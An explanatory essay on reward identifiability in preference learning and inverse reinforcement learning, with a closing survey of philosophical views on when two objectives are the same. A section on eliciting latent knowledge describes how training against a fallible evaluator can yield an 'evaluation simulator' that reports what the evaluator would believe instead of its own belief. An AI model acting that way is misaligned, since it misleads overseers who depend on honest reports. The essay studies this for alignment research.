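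Comparisons between segments of equal length also cannot reveal a constant added to every reward, which matters in tasks whose length can vary. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, with no discounting. Adding 2 to every reward raises the partial return of any n-step segment by 2n, so the gap between two segments of equal length stays the same. If a step on rough ground has a reward of −2 instead of −1, a two-step segment on smooth ground has a partial return of −2, and one with a single rough step has −3. After the change, these become 2 and 1. The annotator prefers the smooth segment 73% of the time under both reward functions, but on smooth ground the best policy changes from reaching the goal as quickly as possible to never reaching it.

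| Course of action | Return at −1 per step | Return at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 3 steps | −3 | 3 |
| Reach the goal in 10 steps | −10 | 10 |
| Avoid the goal for 1,000 steps | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The change turns an objective of finishing quickly into one of never finishing. If all episodes had the same length, it would raise every return by the same amount and be harmless. Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. In their experiments on grid worlds of variable length, learning from partial returns performed "catastrophically poorly" without a stopgap correction, with both simulated and human preferences.

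This result limits a common description of what preference learning achieves. In *UBP2*, a method for teaching simulated robots, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) claim only to learn a proxy from the class of reward functions that produce the same preferences as the true one. This aim is reasonable for objectives like theirs, which sum rewards over a fixed number of steps. When a task's length can vary, though, the same class can contain both a reward function that favors finishing quickly and one that favors never finishing.

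The third failure is that comparisons of one-step segments provide no evidence about the discount factor γ, because the partial return of a one-step segment is just its immediate reward. Changing γ can still change the best policy, as it did for R₂ in the chain. Knox and colleagues point out that prominent work on fine-tuning language models uses one-step segments, with a whole response as the step. In that setting, γ makes no difference if the episode ends after one response, but it does if the objective covers a longer conversation.

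### Comparing fragments of different lengths

Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the reward for every possible step exactly. This is compatible with the results above because their theorem allows fragments of any length, including an empty fragment with no steps and a return of 0. Comparing one step with the empty fragment reveals the sign and size of the step's reward, which comparisons between segments of equal length cannot do. In the task with the goal, an annotator prefers a step with a reward of −1 to no step 27% of the time, and 73% of the time after we add 2 to the reward.

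The theorem also rules out the other two failures by assuming that the learner knows γ and that annotators make mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in returns multiplied by a known β. Other kinds of comparison leave more of the reward function undetermined.

| What annotators compare | Changes to the reward function that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Fragments of any length, with noise | Changes to impossible steps |
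| Complete trajectories, with noise | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps |
| Fragments of any length, without noise | Positive scaling and changes to impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps 0 at 0 |
| Lotteries over complete trajectories, without noise | The same as for complete trajectories with noise, plus positive scaling |

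The potential must be the same in every starting state because these annotators also compare trajectories that begin in different states. Similarly, f(x) would reduce to a single constant only if annotators compared language model responses to different prompts.

As with demonstrations, noisy choices reveal more than error-free ones. In the gamble, with β = 1, an annotator mistakenly prefers the safe outcome to the win about once in 8,100 comparisons if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. With enough data, these frequencies distinguish the two reward functions, but the amount needed shows that unlimited data can be a demanding assumption. Asking annotators to compare the whole gamble with the safe action, which is a comparison of lotteries, would distinguish the reward functions even if annotators made no mistakes.

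### When the noise model is wrong

Inferring the sizes of rewards from mistakes works only if the noise model is right. A preference rate of 73% implies a reward gap of 1 if β is 1, but a gap of 2 if β is 0.5. If β is the same for all comparisons, assuming the wrong value changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. But suppose annotators judge short answers carefully, with β = 2, and long answers carelessly, with β = 0.5. If both true gaps are 1, they pick the better short answer 88% of the time and the better long answer 62% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers gaps of 2 and 0.5, even though only the annotators' care differed.

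If the model also learns the noise, comparisons alone determine even less. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each response's reward as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with its own average and spread. Preferences then determine neither the level of the rewards nor the common scale of rewards and spreads. To fix both, the paper adds labels that record whether a response exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if a response exceeds a threshold of 0 with probability 84% and a threshold of 1 with probability 50%, its average must be 1 and its spread about 1.

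People may also judge segments by something other than the sum of their rewards. In the task with a reward of −1 per step, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it have the same partial return, so the standard model predicts an even split. Knox and colleagues expect people to prefer the steps towards the goal. They propose a model in which preferences depend on a segment's regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of optimal ones. They prove that unlimited comparisons generated by this model identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies, even without noise and with γ unknown. In a delivery game, the regret model also predicted human choices better than the standard one and produced policies that better matched the intended objective. However, it assumes that annotators can recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder in unfamiliar tasks.

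Sometimes no set of scores fits people's choices. Suppose that annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are all equal, as they would be for annotators with no preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training always moves towards the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They tested this with two simulated sets of preferences, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. As the data grew, both led to the same scores, even though their comparison data differed.

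### Pairs that nobody compared

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, Pukdee and colleagues guarantee the right preference probabilities only for pairs that appear in the data. Suppose annotators compare response A with B and C with D, and A and C each win 73% of the time. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these results, and so do scores of 1, 0, 11 and 10. Under the first set, A would usually beat D, but under the second, D would almost always beat A. Comparisons between B and C would link the two pairs and determine the differences between all four scores.

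*ResponseRank* (2025) applies the same reasoning to broader categories of data. For example, if annotators compare code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing scores for code with scores in other domains.

A neural network does not learn a separate score for each response, so comparisons of some responses also affect its scores for others. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well this works with a quantity they call connectivity. For two candidate score functions f and g, they calculate

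Two reward functions, f and g, can be compared using a ratio. The numerator is the average squared difference between the reward gaps that f and g assign to the compared pairs. The denominator is the average variance of f − g across responses to each prompt in the intended use.

Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio across all pairs of functions that the network could learn. A value near 0 means two functions can nearly agree on every comparison in the data and still disagree widely in use. In the corridor, the coin reward and the right-cell reward have a ratio of 0 if all comparisons come from training levels and the intended use includes levels with the coin on the left.

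Pukdee and colleagues tested the idea on four public preference datasets. They trained a simple scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, using the same frozen language model to represent the text, and tested all four layers on pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. The margin in the table is the typical size of the learned gaps.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
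|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Training on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety, led to lower accuracy than training on SHP, despite their larger margins. This fits the theory that poor coverage of the test comparisons reduces accuracy. The relationship is loose, though, since PKU-SafeRLHF has much lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but slightly higher accuracy. The test labels came from another preference model, so accuracy here measures agreement with that model rather than with people. In simulations where the true scores were known, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

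Connectivity is useful because developers can estimate it before they rely on a preference model, as long as they know which responses the model will score. This is hard to know in reinforcement learning because training changes the responses.

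## The view that objectives are the same only if they agree in every environment

Demonstrations and comparisons leave doubt about cases outside the data, and developers often don't know which of those cases a system will meet. One response is a stricter view, which treats two objectives as the same only if they agree in every environment an agent could meet, including those nobody has observed.

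Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define two reward functions as behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount rate. They write that such functions "are not really 'different' reward functions", only different representations of the same incentives. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that equivalent functions differ at most by positive scaling and a constant added to every state. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore the same objective as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policies here because the agent collects rewards forever. It mattered in the earlier task because reaching the goal ended the rewards.

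### Why unobserved environments matter

A policy describes what an agent does in one environment. A reward function is useful mainly because it also implies what the agent would do if its actions had different effects.

The myopic reward function described earlier rewards an expert's usual choices regardless of their consequences, so an agent with it can match the expert in one environment but not in another. Suppose a driver who wants to cross a river takes the bridge 80% of the time and the ferry 20% of the time. If the bridge closes and its road now leads back to the start, the driver will switch to the ferry, but an agent with the myopic reward function will still head for the bridge 80% of the time. The driver and the agent have the same objective if only choices in the original environment count, but different objectives if choices in other environments count too.

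Economists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite a 1976 critique by the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people change their decision rules when government policy changes. A model fitted to their old decisions then predicts badly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Tobin tax, a tax on financial transactions. Predicting the tax's effect requires knowing what investors want from trading, as well as how they traded without it.

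This view depends on what counts as part of the environment. In the chain of three states, lowering the discount rate γ was enough to distinguish R₁ from its shaped version R₂. The two are therefore different objectives if the discount rate is part of the environment, as Amin and Singh treat it, but the same objective if it is part of the agent.

### The transfer theorem

Two reward functions that favor the same action in one environment can favor different actions in another. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chance, and the only alternative is a safe action with a reward of 0. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, and another gives 11 for A and −9 for B. Both give the first action an average reward of 1, so both favor it over the safe action. In an environment where that action always leads to B, the first function still favors it, but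 the second favors the safe action.

| Chance of A | Chance of B | Average reward if A and B give 1 and 1 | Average reward if A and B give 11 and −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (training) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −7 |

In training, both functions favour the risky action by the same margin. When B becomes more likely, the first function still favours the risky action, but the second favours the safe one.

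Skalse and colleagues prove that the error in the new environment can take any value at all. Choose any target for the average reward of each action in each state where the transition probabilities have changed. Some reward function then hits every target and still has the same average rewards as the true function in training, so it differs from the true function only by S′-redistribution. In the example, the rewards x for A and y for B must satisfy two equations:

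0.5x + 0.5y = 1

0.9x + 0.1y = L

For a target average L, the solution is x = (L − 0.2)/0.8 and y = 2 − x. A target of 9 gives x = 11 and y = −9, and a target of 100 gives x = 124.75 and y = −122.75. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other.

The theorem applies to any data that a learner could compute from Q-values, including demonstrations by all three kinds of expert described earlier. It does not apply to direct comparisons of the two outcomes, where a person with the second reward function would prefer A and a person with the first would be indifferent.

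A common case is a robot that learns in a simulator whose physics differs slightly from the real world. Skalse and colleagues warn that even small differences can remove any guarantee, but rewards must be very large to mislead when the difference is small. If the chance of A rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, an average of 9 requires rewards of 401 and −399. If the designer knows that every reward is between −11 and 11, the average must stay between 0.8 and 1.2. The theorem does not assume a limit on the size of rewards, but such a limit gives some protection against small changes.

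Like S′-redistribution, the theorem also requires rewards that can depend on the next state. Some ambiguity can remain even without such rewards, because the outcomes may differ in reward one step later. Suppose the risky action always gives 1, and the next step gives 10 after A and −10 after B. With γ = 0.9 and equal chances, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the same as if both later rewards were 0. If the chance of A is 0.9 instead, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, whereas with later rewards of 0 it would still be 1.

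### Goal-environment ambiguity

The transfer theorem concerns reward functions that a learner infers from data, but a similar problem arises when developers choose the reward themselves and train an agent on it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how variables affect each other, with separate nodes for the agent's decisions and for utility, the quantity that training rewards. Changing the probabilities in the graph gives a new distribution. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy is optimal on each of them.

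A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if they have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. The corridor with the coin always in cell 5 is ambiguous between the coin reward and the right-cell reward. Ũ diverges substantially from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal under Ũ performs very poorly under U. The right-cell reward diverges substantially from the coin reward when the coin is in cell 1.

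From these definitions, Friedl and colleagues prove a general lemma about goal misgeneralisation. Suppose developers reward U, and their training method may produce any agent that is robustly capable on the training distributions. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ in new situations. The proof has four steps:

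1. Consider an agent that pursues Ũ capably on every distribution.
2. On the training distributions, its policies are optimal by Ũ, so the ambiguity makes them optimal by U as well.
3. It is therefore one of the agents that the training method may produce.
4. On the distribution where the two functions diverge, its policies are very poor by U.

In the corridor, this is the agent that always walks right.

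The third step depends on the premise that training is indifferent between capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. The "may" in the conclusion likewise describes what the developers cannot rule out, not a probability. A method could produce coin-seeking agents every time and still count as indifferent if its developers had no way of knowing this. If they did know it, the premise would be false and the lemma would not apply. Evidence about which objectives training tends to produce therefore bears on whether the premise is true.

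### Honest answers and the evaluator's answers

The lemma's main use is in eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes. The difficult questions concern latent variables, which the developers cannot observe. In one of the paper's examples, a system receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers ask it whether the sun was shining.

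An honest answer gives the value that is most probable according to the agent's own model of the world, while a truthful answer gives the actual value. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the honest answers of a sufficiently capable agent with enough information are exactly the truthful ones. Even so, trying to reward true answers may not train honesty, because the reward comes from an evaluator who can only judge whether an answer seems true. This could produce an evaluation simulator, an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would believe instead of the answer it believes itself.

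Suppose a human engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and developers reward an agent for matching the labels. Two theorems cover the two ways the engineer can be fallible.

In the first case, the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. For example, if the engineer always overlooks a certain kind of bug, the agent gets no reward for reporting it but is rewarded for predicting that the engineer will miss it. Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them. The proof also assumes that the agent's answers affect nothing except its reward.

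In the second case, the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code. Predicting the correct label and predicting the engineer's label are equally good on every training example, so the environment is ambiguous between the two goals. The goals call for different labels on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. By the lemma, a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.

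The first theorem describes reward misspecification. The reward favours the wrong answer on some training cases, so better optimisation makes the agent less honest. The second describes a possible goal misgeneralisation, in which no observed case shows anything wrong. "Impossibility" in the title means that no training method of this kind is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't imply that honest agents are rare.

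The second theorem applies very widely, because every human evaluator would make mistakes somewhere. This makes it little help in choosing between training methods. It applies both to a method that trains on three kinds of bug and to one that trains on a thousand, if the engineer would miss some other kind. The larger training set rules out more of the alternative goals, but the theorem does not measure this difference. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use evidence from inside the model as well as its behaviour.

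### How far behaviour predicts an agent elsewhere

An agent's behaviour in a new environment can be hard to predict even when observers know its objective, because they may not know what it believes about that environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* measures this uncertainty. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment. Observers can see the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model.

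In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Its objective is to make as many patients healthy as possible. A patient's health also depends on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. Two models of the world fit all the training data but make different predictions for these patients. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the result of treatment 0 and the second is the result of treatment 1, where 1 means healthy.

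| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Training result, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1 for patients on the drug, and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0. Both agents have the same objective, and no amount of training data can show which model an agent has.

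The data do limit what the agent can believe. Types 1 and 4 already have a blood pressure of 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 makes both types healthy and treatment 0 makes only one of them healthy, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.2 in the overall average. The other 60% of patients could add anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the agent must believe that treatment 1's total advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. Since it could be negative or positive, observers can't rule out either treatment. If 80% of patients had a blood pressure of 1 in training, with results in the same proportions, the range would be 0.2 to 0.6, and observers could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

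The paper proves a general version of this calculation. It gives the exact condition under which observers can rule out a decision when a change fixes some variables at known values. Data from several environments tighten the bounds. If the agent knows that some variables will change but nobody can specify how, observers cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

Uncertainty about the objective widens the bounds further. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own measure of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the real measure does. The lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumption about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, the lowest value possible.

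If two medical systems choose different treatments in a new environment, they may have different objectives or only different beliefs, so their behaviour alone may not show whether their objectives differ. Planning uses a goal and a world model to find a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to find a goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add the third direction in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent can achieve many multi-step goals, its policy and those goals together reveal a model of its environment. To compare objectives, we therefore have to hold beliefs fixed and ask what each objective would favour if the agent understood the new environment correctly.

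### Learning from several environments

The equations behind the transfer theorem also suggest a remedy, which is to observe the expert in another environment. In training, the learner can infer from the risky action only that x + y = 2. Suppose it also observes a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 in an environment where the chance of A is 0.9. If the risky action's average reward there is 1, the expert takes it 73% of the time. If the average is 9, the expert takes it 99.99% of the time. Observing the second frequency would imply that 0.9x + 0.1y = 9, which combined with x + y = 2 gives x = 11 and y = −9.

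The two environments need to differ enough. If the chance of A in the second is only 0.51, an error of 0.1 in the estimated average changes the estimate of x by 5. With three possible outcomes, the learner would need three environments.

Cao and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with many steps, where rewards depend on the state and action. They assume a maximum-entropy expert, with weight λ on the entropy bonus. If the expert's policy is π, the reward function must have the form

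R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)],

where v(s) is the expected return from state s, including the bonuses. In a single environment, any choice of v gives a reward function that fits the policy, so one number per state remains free. The myopic reward function is the case where v is 0 everywhere.

A second expert with the same reward function in a different environment gives a second formula, with its own policy and v. The two formulas must give the same reward for every state and action. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments are different enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant. A different discount rate in the same environment can also be enough.

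Rolland and colleagues give a test that a computer can run to check whether environments are "different enough". They arrange the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and calculate its rank, the number of independent columns. The reward function is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In all 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was 35, as required. In a grid of 100 cells, changing how often the agent moved at random was enough to meet the condition.

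The conditions are strict. Both experts must have the same reward function and choose actions as the theory assumes, and the learner must know λ, the discount rates and the transition probabilities.

Amin and Singh study a learner that can choose the environments in which it observes an expert who never makes mistakes. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to cell x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from cell y, which lies on the way. The learner can find out which is true by building walls. In one layout, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

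If the learner can set any transition probabilities, a few environments are enough. The learner first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates in each environment. It then lets the agent choose between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. Each environment can test all states at once, so 1,000 states need about 10 environments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

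This method requires rewards that depend only on the state. It also cannot identify an agent that is indifferent to everything, since such an agent might happen to behave like any other. Few experimenters have that much control over an environment. When experimenters must choose from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose picking at each step the one guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. They prove that this needs only slightly more environments than the best possible strategy.

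A learner cannot detect some differences between reward functions, however many experts it observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, which changes over time but isn't affected by anything else in the task, including the agent's actions. An agent that gets an extra reward of 5 on every windy day makes the same choices as one that doesn't, because it cannot make the day windier. This holds even if the experts live in places with different amounts of wind.

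### Checking agreement without testing every environment

When both reward functions are written down, a proof can cover every environment at once, even though nobody can list them all or test a system in each one. Ng and colleagues' theorem on potential shaping does this for a fixed discount rate. Amin and Singh showed that two reward functions that depend only on the state are equivalent exactly when they match after each is rescaled so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1.

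When the true reward function is hidden, developers may need to know only whether the learned one will work in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues also give an exact condition for this. The learned reward function is sure to produce the right policy in the new environment if observing another expert there would not narrow down the reward function further. Developers can check this from the transition probabilities, without observing that expert.

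One test of the condition used a grid where wind pushes the agent around. The reward function could not be fully determined because the agent's actions did not affect the wind. But after observing four experts under different wind patterns, a learner could train an optimal agent for any other pattern. In a model of business investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to determine the reward function. Data from two levels of economic volatility, 0.02 and 0.04, were still enough to find the right policy at a level of 0.6.

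These methods answer the objection for small, well-understood tasks. They require a complete list of states and the transition probabilities in both the old and new environments. Nobody has such a list for a language model that answers questions from the public. In that setting, developers can use the standard to define their goal, but they cannot confirm that they have reached it.

It is also hard to decide which environments an agent "could meet". The reward for windy days doesn't affect an agent's behavior if the agent can't affect the wind, but it would affect the behavior of an agent that controls a large fan. The two reward functions are therefore different objectives if the standard includes environments with such fans, but the same objective if it includes only environments where nobody can control the wind.

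## The view that objectives can differ even when they never disagree

Counting two objectives as the same whenever they agree in every environment still treats an objective as a set of verdicts. Some philosophers would say this omits how people think of what they want and why they want it, which may differ even when the verdicts could not.

### Extension, intension and finer distinctions

The extension of a general term is the class of things it is true of. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) gives the example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which perhaps have the same extension but clearly differ in meaning. He also repeats the logician Gottlob Frege's example of "the Evening Star" and "the Morning Star". Both names refer to the planet Venus, but astronomers had to discover this, so the names cannot have the same meaning. Frege said that they differ in sense,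 which is the way a name presents the thing it names.

Under an extensional standard, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are the same if every actual animal with one organ has the other. An intensional standard applies the same test to all possible cases and separates the two terms, because an animal could have a heart and no kidney. Requiring objectives to agree in every environment is an intensional test. A hyperintensional standard separates even some descriptions that apply to the same things in every possible case.

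*Hyperintensional Logic* (Cresswell, 1975) introduced the word "hyperintensional" for contexts such as "she believes that …". People often believe one sentence without believing another that is logically equivalent to it. This would be impossible if the content of a sentence were just the set of possible worlds where it is true, because the two sentences would have the same content. Cresswell's solution, adapted from David Lewis, gives each complex sentence both an intension and a meaning. The intension is the result of applying the parts to one another, while the meaning is a structured list of the parts. "It is raining" and "it is not the case that it is not raining" have the same intension, but only the second has a meaning that contains two negations. Belief then operates on meanings. In programming terms, the intension is like a table of a program's outputs, and the meaning is like its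 source code.

### Wanting under a description

Wanting, like believing, seems to depend on how its object is described. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021), the Sheriff of Nottingham can be looking for Robin Hood without looking for Robin of Locksley, although they are the same man.

The sheriff's ignorance might explain this case. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that people who miss a necessary equivalence have failed to grasp what one of the sentences expresses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a mathematician who wonders whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes understands the question.

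Fine (2026) gives a case that does not depend on ignorance in *Hyperintensionality*, a debate with Timothy Williamson. Someone tells a boy named Johnny, "You may have ice cream." In classical logic, "Johnny has ice cream" is equivalent to "Johnny has ice cream, or he has ice cream and chocolate." Permission to do one thing or another normally allows either, so Johnny concludes that he may have chocolate too. The same reasoning would allow him anything at all. Fine argues that the two sentences differ in meaning because only one kind of fact can make the short sentence true, while two kinds can make the long one true. If this is right, a system that takes written instructions cannot safely replace an instruction with a logical equivalent, because it could then derive permissions that nobody gave.

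### Equal sides and equal angles

Suppose one person collects equilateral triangles and another collects equiangular triangles. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, so the two collectors can never disagree about a triangle. If they are then given four-sided figures and asked to carry on in the same way, the first would naturally collect rhombuses and the second rectangles.

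| Figure | Reward for equal sides | Reward for equal angles |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle with sides 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle with sides 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Square | 1 | 1 |
| Rhombus with angles of 60° and 120° | 1 | 0 |
| Rectangle, 2 by 3 | 0 | 1 |

If the only inputs are triangles, a reward function cannot represent this difference. A mathematical function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so two functions that pair the same inputs with the same outputs are the same function. This differs from partial identifiability because there is only one reward function, described in two ways.

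Other kinds of goal specification can preserve the difference. A written description can specify "sides" or "angles". One program can compare three lengths and another three angles, and if neither checks the number of corners first, the two give different answers for a rhombus. A trained network might have come to respond to lengths or to corners. But a set of example pictures doesn't preserve the difference, because a picture of an equilateral triangle is also a picture of an equiangular one.

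The philosopher Elliott Sober used a similar case to argue that the difference is in the world, not just in our words. *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* (Marshall, 2022) describes Sober's imaginary machine, which passes pieces of wire through two detectors in turn. The first lets through only closed figures with straight sides, and the second only wires with three angles, so everything that comes out is a triangle. Sober concluded that a wire comes out because it is a closed figure with three *angles*, not because it is a closed figure with three *sides*, even though the two properties always go together. The second detector responds to angles, since it would accept a wire bent into a W, which has three angles but four sides.

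Marshall replies that the angle detector responds only to the wire's having three angles. The W has three angles but not three sides, so the example does not separate two properties that must always go together. The reply also helps anyone who wants to judge objectives by their verdicts alone. Two mechanisms that agree on every triangle can differ inside, but the difference may be that one of their parts would respond differently to inputs that the whole machine never passes to it.

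A program's structure also doesn't always reveal its purpose. A designer who wants equal angles might still write the program that measures sides, because a ruler is cheaper than a protractor.

### When an agent's concepts change

An extensionalist can say that the collectors' objectives seem to differ in this example only because we are considering four-sided figures. The collectors have one objective if they judge only triangles and two if they judge all polygons, but in the second case there is an ordinary disagreement about rhombuses.

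This reply requires a fixed range of cases, but an agent that learns may change the concepts it uses to describe cases. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies agents that replace their ontology, meaning their model of what states the world can be in. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. Its utility function is not defined for the new states, so the agent can't plan until it has translated the old goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

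One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same format when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside the agent, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. The alternative is a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. A new state is then worth the average utility of the old states it maps to:

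U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t), summed over the old states t.

To find φ, a computer searches for two maps between the models, one in each direction, that make the models match as closely as possible. Translating a state into the old model, taking an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as taking the action directly in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

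De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The best map the search found matches new cells 1, 2, 4 and 5 with old cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, and splits new cell 3 about evenly between old cells 2 and 3. Only the right-hand cell therefore has a utility of 1, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition about what the agent should do.

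The programmer could have described the same goal as standing three steps from the left end. This describes the same cell and gives the same utility function in the old model, but it describes a different cell in the new one. We can also apply de Blanc's map to a goal of standing in the third of the four cells.

| Goal in the four-cell model | Cell it picks out in the five-cell model | Result of de Blanc's map |
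|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 5 | Cell 5 |
| Stand three steps from the left end | 4 | Cell 5 |
| Stand one step from the right end | 4 | Cell 4, with about half the utility for cell 3 |
| Stand two steps from the left end | 3 | Cell 4, with about half the utility for cell 3 |

The map cannot do better, because de Blanc requires it to depend only on the structure of the two models. If the designer wanted the agent three steps from the left end because a charging socket is there, the translated goal takes the agent past the socket. The designer's description of the goal contained the information needed to prevent this, but the utility function did not.

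De Blanc suggests that programmers could translate the utility function into a family of possible models before switching the agent on. An extensionalist can then say that the real objective is this complete function, and that the two corridor goals are different functions. I think this is correct, but whoever chooses the translation still needs to know whether the goal concerned the end of the corridor or the distance from the left.

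A description of an objective does not always determine how it applies to new cases either. "Keep the atoms moving at this speed" is hard to apply in a model without atoms. Even the collector of equilateral triangles could go on to collect rectangles by the rule "equal sides for triangles, equal angles for everything else", and sceptics ask why this would be the wrong way to continue.

### Outcomes and frames in decision theory

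Decision theorists similarly dispute what counts as a single outcome. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function over the three outcomes fits them. The cycle disappears if staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome.

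If any difference can separate two outcomes, however, no choices are ever inconsistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related point about someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Without limits on the form of the utility function, we could explain the purchases by giving a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence. Broome separates outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, so his theory depends on reasons before anyone assigns a utility. Still, Maurice's two ways of staying at home have different histories, so they can count as different under an intensional standard.

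Framing effects are harder to accommodate because they involve one outcome under two descriptions. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but when the same option was described as "400 people will die", 78% preferred the gamble.

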